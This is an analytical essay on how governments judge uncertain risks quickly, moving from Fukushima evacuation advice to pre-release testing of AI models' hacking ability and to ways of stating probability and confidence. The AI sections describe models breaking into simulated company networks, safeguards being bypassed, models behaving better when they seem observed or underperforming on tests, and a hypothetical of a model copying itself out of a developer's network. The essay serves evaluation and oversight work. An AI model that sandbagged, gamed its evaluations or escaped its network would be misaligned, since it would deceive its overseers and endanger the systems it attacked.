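The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March stopped the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Unit 4 had been shut down for maintenance, with all its fuel in a storage pool near the top of the building. On 15 March that building exploded. Von Hippel and Schoeppner explain in *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools* that experts around the world assumed the pool had lost most of its water and the hot fuel had produced hydrogen. This was a sensible guess, because hydrogen from melting fuel had already caused explosions at two other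 units.

The guess was wrong. The hydrogen had leaked in from Unit 3 through an exhaust system that the two units shared. TEPCO, the plant's owner, flew a helicopter past on 16 March, and a brief glimpse of water convinced the company that the fuel was still covered. NRC staff continued to doubt this for more than a week. The glimpse was weak evidence, but it was the only direct observation anyone had, while the belief that the pool was dry was inferred from the explosion.

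#### The 50-mile calculation

On 16 March, the United States advised its citizens within 50 miles of the plant to leave, or to stay indoors if they could not leave safely. Japan had evacuated people within 12 miles. Senator Jim Webb asked for the assumptions behind the American figure, and the NRC (2011) sent him two computer calculations.

| | First calculation, 15 March | Second calculation, 16 March |
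|---|---|---|
| Source of the release | Unit 2 | Units 2, 3 and 4 |
| Assumed damage | Core melts through the reactor vessel; containment fails totally; nothing filters the release | 30% core damage at Units 2 and 3; Unit 4's pool 100% damaged |
| Duration | About 10 hours | About 15 hours |
| Weather | Light winds, stable air, some rain | Stronger winds, no rain |
| Radioactivity released | 170 million curies | 210 million curies |

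In the second calculation, staff represented three separate units as one larger version of Unit 2. The estimated doses were much lower than in the first calculation despite the bigger release, because the fuel had two more days to decay and stronger winds spread the material more thinly.

In the first calculation, a person 50 miles away would receive 8.1 rem, eight times the dose at which American guidelines call for protective action. The calculation stopped at 50 miles, so on its own it could show only that people within that distance would need protection if everything failed, not that 50 miles was far enough. A reader who saw "50 miles" in a travel warning would not have guessed that it was also the limit of the model.

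The first calculation also overestimated the size of the release. It included 2.5 million curies (about 93 petabecquerels) of caesium-137, the material mainly responsible for making land uninhabitable for years. The whole plant released 6 to 20 petabecquerels, so the NRC's staff had assumed roughly 5 to 15 times too much.

Gregory Jaczko, the NRC's chairman, argued in the letter to Webb that events had shown the advice was appropriate, because three cores had suffered serious damage and Japan had raised its estimate of the release. This is not a strong defence, since the release was still far smaller than the one in the calculation. The NRC's better argument is that it had little information and that leaving was a small burden for most of the Americans concerned. The NRC later described the calculations as "worst case, hypothetical" in *Emergency Planning Zones* (2014), and said that it would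 not have to rely on such assumptions at an American plant, where it has two resident inspectors and direct data links.

Jaczko was wrong to tell Congress that the spent fuel pool at Fukushima Unit 4 was dry, but the pool did have a narrow escape later. *Oak Ridge researchers prove Fukushima Unit 4 spent fuel pool NEVER a danger*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, attacks his mistake but goes too far the other way. TEPCO pumped in water from 22 March and thought it had filled the pool because water was running into an overflow tank, but some of the water was going straight into that tank. TEPCO first measured the level directly on 12 April, and found that unplanned leakage from the neighbouring reactor well had helped to keep the fuel covered. Von Hippel and Schoeppner calculate that without the leak, a fire could have begun around 9 April and forced 1.6 million people to move,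 even with the wind blowing mostly out to sea.

#### Britain's worst case for Tokyo

British ministers had to decide whether British citizens should leave Tokyo, some 140 miles from the Fukushima plant. SAGE met on 13 March under John Beddington, the chief scientific adviser. *JB's advice about Fukushima* (Thomas, 2013) reproduces the minutes. The group acknowledged that its information came from international organisations and websites, and that none came directly from the Japanese authorities.

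In SAGE's reasonable worst case, a reactor core would melt through its vessel and react with the concrete below, throwing radioactive material up to 500 metres into the air. The wind would blow towards Tokyo, and rain would bring the material down. Even then, very little would reach the city, and people could stay indoors while the cloud passed. SAGE agreed unanimously that nobody needed to leave Tokyo.

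The minutes also record that three of the plant's six reactors were closed for maintenance and "provide no threat". The building of one of them, Unit 4, exploded two days later, and within 24 hours of a cabinet briefing events had gone beyond the worst case given to ministers, according to Wright (2011), in *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor*. Beddington recalled in BCCJ Acumen's *BCCJ Event June 2011* (2011) that the Cabinet Office asked for a more dramatic scenario. SAGE's "enhanced" worst case included releases from three reactor cores and from fuel ponds holding the equivalent of six more. SAGE did not change its advice on Tokyo, although the minutes record that the effects of the ponds were unclear because nobody knew what was in them.

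On 17 March the British government nevertheless told its citizens to "consider leaving" Tokyo. Beddington explained the change on a call with the embassy the next day, saying that at the beginning of the week the concern had mainly been about meltdowns, according to the Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing*.

Japanese advisers' worst case was much grimmer. On 25 March Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, reported to the prime minister that a fire in Unit 4's pool might require compulsory relocation as far as 110 to 170 kilometres away. He added that people might choose to leave areas up to 250 kilometres away, a range that includes central Tokyo, about 225 kilometres from the plant. *Fukushima Crisis Concealed* (2025) describes how the government kept the report secret.

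Kondo and SAGE contradict each other less than they seem to. SAGE was mostly considering the radiation people would receive as a cloud passed over, which shelter reduces. Kondo used limits for caesium on the ground, which stays for decades. SAGE's answer was right for a British visitor deciding whether to leave that week. A minister who wanted to know whether Tokyo could become uninhabitable should not have been reassured by it, but might easily have been, because both questions sound like "Is Tokyo safe?"

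#### Forecasts that nobody used

Japan also had SPEEDI, a computer system that predicted where the wind would carry radioactive material. The instruments that should have measured the size of the release had failed, so SPEEDI's operators assumed a release of one unit an hour. The resulting maps could show which way the material would travel, but not what dose anyone would receive. Officials did not use the maps to plan the first evacuations, and published none until 23 March. By then, some residents of the town of Namie had fled north-west, where the heaviest contamination came down.

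Officials had a reason to withhold the SPEEDI maps, because people might have mistaken a forecast that used an invented number for a measurement. But the evacuation orders covered circular areas, which in effect assumed that the wind blew equally in every direction. The maps needed only a sentence explaining that they could be trusted for direction but not for dose.

### Checking an alarming AI result

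Suppose AI testers find on a Tuesday that a new model broke into a copy of a bank's network in 14 of 20 attempts, when the previous model succeeded in two. The developer plans to release the new model on Friday. The testers can't repeat three weeks of work by then, but they can check the result.

They should start by reading the raw logs, the full record of the model's commands and how the bank's computers responded. The score of 14, like the display at SAC, could be the result of a fault, in this case in the scoring program. A tester who reads the logs may find that the program counted an attempt as successful because the model wrote that it had succeeded, or may find that someone had left a password in a file. Any rerun should use a separate copy of the test system. After test data got into its live warning system, NORAD built a separate site for developing and testing software to prevent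 such errors, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, the US government's auditors.

A second team should then try to get the same result by a different route. It needs its own practice network and its own way of recognising a break-in, because sharing these would make the two teams like two displays fed by one computer. It should also write down its result before it sees the first team's. Both teams still get the model from the developer, so somebody has to check that they are connected to the right version. If both have the wrong one, they will agree with each other and both be wrong. The teams should also check that they are counting the same thing. If one measures break-ins without human help and the other allows hints, two scores of 14 confirm each other no better than the two readings of 1,200 did.

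The value of a second test depends on how common the danger is. Missile attacks are so rare that a single alarm is nearly always false. The invented figures used earlier for AI assumed two dangerous models among 40 and a test that wrongly flags one in ten of the rest. With those figures, about a third of alarms are real before anyone has checked them. If a second independent test of the same quality also flags the model, that rises to about 84%. AI testers therefore have less excuse than a missile-warning officer for dismissing the first alarm, and more reason to report it immediately, marked as unconfirmed.

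While the second team works, the first can list its assumptions on one page. In this example, they might be that the attacker has removed the model's safeguards, that the bank has no security staff watching, and that the practice network is about as well defended as a real one. Beside each assumption, the testers should note who has confirmed it and how the conclusion would change if it were false. The NRC's record of its Fukushima calculations is a good model. A senator could ask about it a month later and get an answer, and readers can see that the calculations stopped at 50 miles. The record would have been more useful to the people deciding on 16 March if it had also identified the assumption that mattered most.

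A page like this also gives anyone who doubts the result something specific to check. The hydrogen scare ended when Stello pointed to a missing reaction, and he could have done so on Friday night if Mattson's team had sent him a list of the reactions they had included. An AI institute could send its page to one specialist outside the team and to the developer's engineers, and ask only what is missing. The engineers have an interest in finding mistakes, as Babcock & Wilcox's did, which is a reason to check what they say rather than to leave them out.

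Officials can take steps that are easy to reverse before these checks are finished. SAC's crews started their engines because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape, and starting the engines didn't commit anyone to war. Hart and Goldwater approved of that step, and recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who respond to it. For the AI model, a government could privately ask banks to have staff on call, or ask the developer to hold the release until Monday, and could reverse either decision after the weekend. A public announcement that the model can rob banks would be much harder to take back, and so would the release of an open-weight model.

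Steps that can be undone still have drawbacks, and people stop taking them seriously after too many false alarms. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. After June 1980, SAC changed the rule so that under most conditions he first had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data.

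## What can be learned about a new AI model in days or weeks

In the bank example, the testers already had a result to check. Producing a result takes most of the time a government has, so testers need to decide which tests to run first.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the institute's change of name in February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Testers first run light, automated tests in many subjects. If these turn up something worrying or surprising, they add manual work, and for the most serious findings they bring in experts to attack the model at length. AISI allowed one to two weeks for the first tier, including quality checks and a report, one to two more for the second, and several weeks for the third. A team that went through the tiers in order would start the third two to four weeks after getting the model. Under the American scheme,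 which allows at most 30 days, it would then have two to 16 days left.

AISI called this scheme an ideal that it was still working towards. Testers can also lose time to problems of their own. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after an incident it reported in August 2026 and resumed most testing around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

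### From question sets to human trials

A model can complete an automated question set in a few hours, and a second model grades the answers using a marking scheme that subject experts wrote. Experts also mark some of the answers so that testers can check the automatic marks against theirs. These tests are cheap enough to cover many subjects and are good at showing where a new model has improved. They are weak evidence of danger, because knowing the answers is only part of carrying out an attack. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

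Agent tasks, in which testers give the model software tools and let it act on its own, take days. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag, which lets a program score the attempt. A cyber range is a larger exercise that requires many linked steps across a simulated network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. Building a range takes much longer than running it. Experts spent five months building Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. The fastest run through it cost about $50 in computing.

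Expert attacks on safeguards take one to several weeks. Specialists may follow a planned scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. They usually try each scenario only once. If a specialist gets past a safeguard in six hours, that shows six hours of skilled work can be enough, but even if two weeks of attempts fail, someone with a different idea might succeed in an afternoon.

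In a human uplift study, one group of novices attempts a task with AI and another attempts it with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The task has to be harmless but similar enough to a dangerous one to be informative. If 10% of novices can complete the task with a search engine and 20% can with AI, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting and supervising that many people and analysing the results will usually take months.

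A trial that finishes after a model's release can still help with the next model. If researchers find that novices start to benefit once models pass a certain score on a question set, testers can watch for that score. The link between score and benefit may weaken as models change, so researchers have to repeat the trial from time to time.

| Test | Time, once the test exists | What testers can conclude |
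|---|---|---|
| Question set | Hours to run; one to two weeks with checks and a report | Which subjects need a closer look |
| Agent tasks and cyber ranges | Days to two weeks | The model can do at least this much under these conditions |
| Expert attacks on safeguards | One to several weeks | Getting past the safeguards can take as little as this much work |
| Trial with novices | Months | People like these do better with the model, by roughly this much |

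### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to look for weaknesses in important software. AISI had tested the model before its release, and UC Today had discussed the results by 15 April in *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* does not give the date the testers got access, so it is hard to tell how much of the work they did in a hurry.

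The testers used capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty and two cyber ranges. They limited the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, in each attempt. They made five attempts at each of the harder tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

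The first range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems and did not finish, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

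AISI concluded that the model was "at least" capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the ranges had no security staff and few of the defensive tools a company might use, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI also expected the model to do better with more tokens.

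The positive findings held up. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiled the public evidence in June. Across about fifteen benchmarks, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend.

The finding that the model failed on Cooling Tower was out of date within five weeks. Anthropic gave AISI a later checkpoint (a saved version of the same model). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by 13 May this checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

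AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version that resembles the one the developer will release. That would give testers more time. Starting early also matters because risks now emerge while companies are still developing their models, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). But an early test can miss a lot, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show. Testers who use an early version should keep a few days to rerun the most important tasks on the final one.

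### What ten or thirty attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. The improvement from three to six successes on The Last Ones could have been luck. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would have got six or more of them about 18% of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the model had improved.

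Failures are easier to misread. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who have seen no successes can rule out, with 95% confidence, only the values of *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3 divided by *n*. After 30 failures the true rate could still be almost 10%.

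| Attempts, all failures | Highest true rate not ruled out | Chance of this result if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% |
| 149 | 2% | 5% |

An attacker who can keep trying is likely to succeed eventually, even if each attempt has only a 2% chance of working. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Testers who made 30 attempts with the same model would probably have seen no successes.

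Repeated attempts may not be independent. A model with a 2% average success rate might break into the same two companies out of a hundred every time and never get into the other 98. A criminal who didn't care which company to rob would probably succeed by trying all hundred. A criminal who wanted to rob a particular bank would gain nothing by repeating the attack, and the bank might notice after the first few attempts. Officials therefore need to know whether the testers attacked one system many times or many systems once each.

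More attempts cost little. At $85 each, 149 attempts come to about $12,700, although newer models may cost more and the developer has to supply enough computing capacity to run the attempts at the same time. If there isn't time for more attempts, testers can learn more from each one by giving credit for partial progress. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but AISI learned much more from its average of 16 steps out of 32 than it would have from a record of ten failures. If a model usually stopped one step short, a minister would have good reason to worry about the next model.

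### Why quick tests understate ability

Testers use the term elicitation for the work of getting a model's best performance. They try different instructions and settings, give the model better tools, find ways round its refusals, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. A team with a week will try fewer methods than a criminal group with six months. AISI wrote in its early account that it was far from being able to claim it had reached the limit of what a determined attacker could get from a model.

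The simplest way to under-elicit a model is to stop the test too soon. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two cyber ranges with different amounts of computing. Each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by about the same amount, and the researchers saw no levelling off. A test with a small computing budget therefore measures only what an attacker with a similar budget could do.

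In one set of tests, AISI deliberately allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models fairly with old ones. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth. The limit was sensible for measuring a trend but would have been a poor choice for finding out whether GPT-5.5 could do the sixth task. Officials who receive a score should ask which purpose the test served.

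Models may also recognise that they are in a test. A practice network, for example, often has no real users, no clutter and an implausibly convenient weakness. If a model behaves better when it appears to be under observation, a test of its conduct will overstate how well it behaves in normal use. In a test of ability, a model could underperform, either because somebody trained it to or for reasons nobody intended. AISI raised the possibility that people might manipulate models to fail particular tests. A short deadline makes these problems harder to detect, because testers have less time to build realistic test environments, check the logs for signs that the model recognised the test, or find out whether extra training brings out a skill the model had not shown.

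Testers can also overestimate a model if they tune their methods on the tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. In the Zero Energy tests, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But a hurried team is more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model lacks, and reading the logs will expose many false successes.

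### Open-weight models

If testers underestimate a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can still watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer loses these options for their copies. Those people can also train the model not to refuse harmful requests. Advice on whether to release the weights is useful only before the release, but advice on defending against the model is still useful afterwards.

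In July 2026 the British and American institutes managed to give such advice in a week. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. CAISI (2026), as the American institute was then called, published the joint findings on 23 July:

- On a benchmark of 41 weaknesses in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses. The most capable models managed it on 20 of the 41 on average.
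- On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.
- It completed that range once in ten attempts.
- Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary and ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. Their main conclusion, that Kimi K3 was well behind the best models, is convincing because the gaps were so large. The score of 0 out of 41 is less reassuring by itself. The 41 weaknesses all came from one piece of software, and even if they were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 7%. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights.

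Six days before the joint findings, AISI had published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. For each open model, AISI found the older closed model that it matched and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, a gap of four months. On the longer cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

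The estimate of four to seven months covers only two open models and only hacking. AISI treated the ranges as weaker evidence because it had few of them. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it had not looked for ways to improve their performance. It declined to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's sudden jump in April.

An open model with similar skills arrived quickly. A lag of four to seven months after April would end between August and November, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that it could build complete attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight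 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, judges GLM-5.3 to be level with closed models from six to seven months earlier, which would be shortly before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 probably had the same kind of skill as Mythos Preview, but less of it.

Even so, GLM-5.3 was capable enough to be dangerous. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some security fixes before they reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from those fixes to an attack that reads files on the computer of anyone who visits a web page. This took about $1,000 of computing.

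The American institute published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, when the weights were already public. A foreign developer may never offer a government early access, so testers may be unable to assess its model in time. They can still use their tests of closed models as an early warning. When AISI found in April that Mythos Preview could take over a weakly defended network, it could have told ministers that anybody might be able to download a model with a similar ability before the end of the year. The forecast would have had a wide margin of error, but it would have given hospitals and banks several months to prepare instead of a few days.

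### Are rushed tests worse than none?

A hurried "we found nothing" can reassure ministers more than it should, as SAGE's estimate of the Covid-19 doubling time did in March 2020. A sceptic could argue that governments should therefore refuse to test a model in two weeks, but some conclusions from such a test carry much more of this risk than others.

| Claim after a short test | Can testers make it? |
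|---|---|
| The model can do this | Yes, if the logs show a real success |
| It is much better at this than the last model | Usually, if both had the same tasks and budget and the gap is large |
| A specialist got past its safeguards in six hours | Yes, until the developer changes them |
| It succeeds 30% of the time | Only roughly, after ten attempts |
| It could break into a real, well-defended bank | Not from a range without defenders |
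| It can't do this | No |
| It is safe to release | No |

A single real success, such as breaking into a computer system, is enough to show that a model can do something, whatever later tests find. A model can hide a skill by holding back in a test, but it can't fake a real break-in. To show that a model can't do something, testers would have to try everything an attacker might try, which they couldn't do in a few weeks or even a few years.

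For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reported no successful attacks by OpenAI's model on fully hardened targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) then reported that the same model had broken into a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planned way in. Both findings can be right, because the targets were different and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But a minister who took the first to mean that well-protected networks were safe from GPT-6 Astra would have underestimated the risk.

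AISI's positive result is much firmer. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the Zero Energy range in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not interrupt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on that range. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the range was not simply easy. AISI had turned off the models' hacking safeguards, and no security team was watching the range, so these results do not give the chance that a member of the public could use the models to rob a real company.

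Without a test, ministers might rely on the developer's own results or on experts' guesses. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". Without the test, the people who built the range and anyone they advised would have continued to believe this.

An institute can reduce the risk of false reassurance by deciding before testing how it will interpret a model's failure. According to AISI's early account, it designs its tests and drafts the report, including the headline statements it expects to make, before the model arrives. It can also draft the wording for a negative result at that stage, such as "no successes in 30 attempts, so the true rate could still be almost 10%". Otherwise, a tired team on the night before a release might write only that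 the model failed.

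## How advisers state what they do not know

A result such as "no successes in 30 attempts" comes from counting, so testers can calculate how far the observed success rate might be from the true one. Ministers also ask questions that nobody can answer by counting, such as whether criminals will use a new model against hospitals this winter. An adviser has to judge how likely that is, and the minister needs to know what the judgement is based on.

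### Probability and confidence

A probability is the chance that a statement is true. A confidence level is a rating of the evidence and reasoning behind that probability. Two analysts might both give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election, one because a careful study found the race to be even and the other because she has not looked into it. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) uses this example to show that the same probability can come with very different levels of confidence. The invented AI examples below pair high and low probabilities with high and low confidence.

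| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | A specialist will almost certainly get past the safeguards within a day (95%). Three specialists have each done it in under six hours. | Criminals are likely to use the model against hospitals this winter (70%). We are guessing from how they used earlier models. |
| **Low probability** | The model is highly unlikely to finish this practice attack on any one attempt (10%). It succeeded in 20 of 200. | There is a remote chance that the model copied itself out of the developer's network (3%). A third of the logs are missing. |

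British intelligence analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), they consider the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. This explanation is more useful than the rating, because a minister can't tell from the word "low" alone whether waiting until tomorrow would help.

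The distinction affected a decision in 2007, when American analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian site called al-Kibar was part of a nuclear weapons programme. They could not find the programme's other parts, so Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, told President Bush that he could offer the judgement only "with low confidence". Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, and decided not to attack.

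Some American intelligence staff think it makes no sense to combine near-certainty with low confidence. In a 2019 paper that the government later released, the National Intelligence University (2024) gave "almost certainly" followed by "low confidence" as an example of nonsense. Analysts with poor evidence should seldom be almost certain, but general knowledge can sometimes justify near-certainty about a case that nobody has examined. For example, an AI tester could be 97% sure that a developer's next model will write better code than its last one without having seen either. The university's more serious complaint is that agencies used different criteria for confidence, seemed to default to "moderate", and confused senior readers.

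Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single rating with three pieces of information: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable experts disagree, and how much the estimate might change with more work. They tested the idea on 223 national security officials, who read about decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue when there was a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were there. Each of the three independently affected how the officials judged the decisions.

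I think the third is the most valuable for urgent advice, because it helps a minister decide whether to wait. In autumn 2010, President Obama asked for more information on whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. By the following spring, the analysts had no feasible way to learn more and the occupants might leave at any time, so Obama stopped waiting. SAGE could have used this kind of statement in March 2020, when it gave a doubling time that new hospital data would overturn within days.

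### Two official yardsticks

Intelligence analysts usually express probabilities in words, and both governments publish scales that define those words. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It offers two sets of terms, which analysts should avoid mixing.

| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
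|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
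| Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The two scales look alike but can give different impressions of the same probability. An event with a 40% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. When the British and American AI institutes write a joint assessment, as they did for Kimi K3 in July 2026, they need to say which scale they are using or, better, give the probability as a number.

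The British ranges also have gaps. An analyst who thinks the chance is 50% has no term for it and has to choose "realistic possibility" or "likely". The American directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, and AI institutes should copy this rule. A reader who sees "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" can easily think that an attack is almost certain.

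### What readers think the words mean

A scale helps only if readers know it and use it. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the scientists meant, and the lowest and highest it could be. One group had no guide to the probability terms, another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two groups saw a numerical range beside each term.

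The table gives the share of people in the first two groups whose whole range agreed with the official definition.

| Term | IPCC definition | No guide | Table available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict test, since a reader who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% would count as only partly right. But when readers erred, they consistently took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, so they underestimated how sure the scientists were that some things would happen and that others would not.

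*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study with the same result, covering 25 samples of people, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. Printing the range beside the term raised average agreement with the official definitions from 27% to 40%. People who had only a link to the table opened it about one time in eight.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, repeated the test with the American intelligence scale and 924 members of the public, mostly Australians. They measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official range. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, so the overlap is 53%.

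| What readers saw | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Term alone | 32% |
| Link to the table | 39% |
| Range that appeared when they moved the mouse over the term | 40% |
| Range in brackets after the term | 66% |

An AI institute that uses these words should therefore print the number every time, as in "unlikely (25–35%)", and not rely on a table at the back. Ministers might do better than the volunteers because they see the terms more often, but the experiments don't show that they would. Readers also disagreed more about the meaning of "unlikely" than of "likely", which is a problem for AI institutes because many of their most important warnings are about unlikely disasters.

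Analysts may object to adding numbers to phrases such as "very unlikely", but they can get used to it. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that did this from 2004 to 2011, writing, for example, "very unlikely (1/10)". Its staff resisted at first because they feared readers would think they had calculated the figures scientifically. According to the unit's Alan Barnes, they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their own judgements.

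### Getting an estimate from several experts in a day

An institute that wants a number quickly could put its experts in a room and ask them to agree. The most senior person may then speak first and pull the others towards his estimate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, offer a method that avoids this. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. For a question about AI it could work like this:

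1. **Investigate.** A facilitator writes a question with a date and a clear test, such as "Will attackers using this model shut down a British hospital's computers before 1 March?" Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest and a best estimate.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names. The experts explain the differences, share evidence and clear up ambiguities in the question. They don't have to agree.
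3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second estimates.

Three experts could do all this in an afternoon by video call. The discussion is often most useful when it reveals that the experts were answering different questions. For example, one may have counted a hospital that switched off its own computers as a precaution, while the others counted only hospitals whose computers attackers had disabled.

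Suppose the second estimates are 10%, 30% and 60%. Their ordinary average is 33%. Another way to combine them uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The three odds are 0.111, 0.429 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0714, and its cube root is their geometric mean, 0.415. Converting back to a probability gives 0.415 / 1.415, or 29%.

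The choice of average hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal when one expert is nearly certain. If the lowest estimate were 0.1% instead of 10%, the ordinary average would fall only to 30%, while the geometric mean of the odds would give 8%. If one expert said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others thought. The geometric mean makes sense if the expert has a good reason for being so sure, but the ordinary average is safer if the expert is just overconfident.

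Both methods can produce estimates that are too cautious when experts have different evidence. Suppose three people each start at 50% and move to 70% after finding a clue. If the clues are independent, together they justify about 93%. If all three people read the same log file, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. The facilitator therefore needs to ask what each estimate is based on before combining them.

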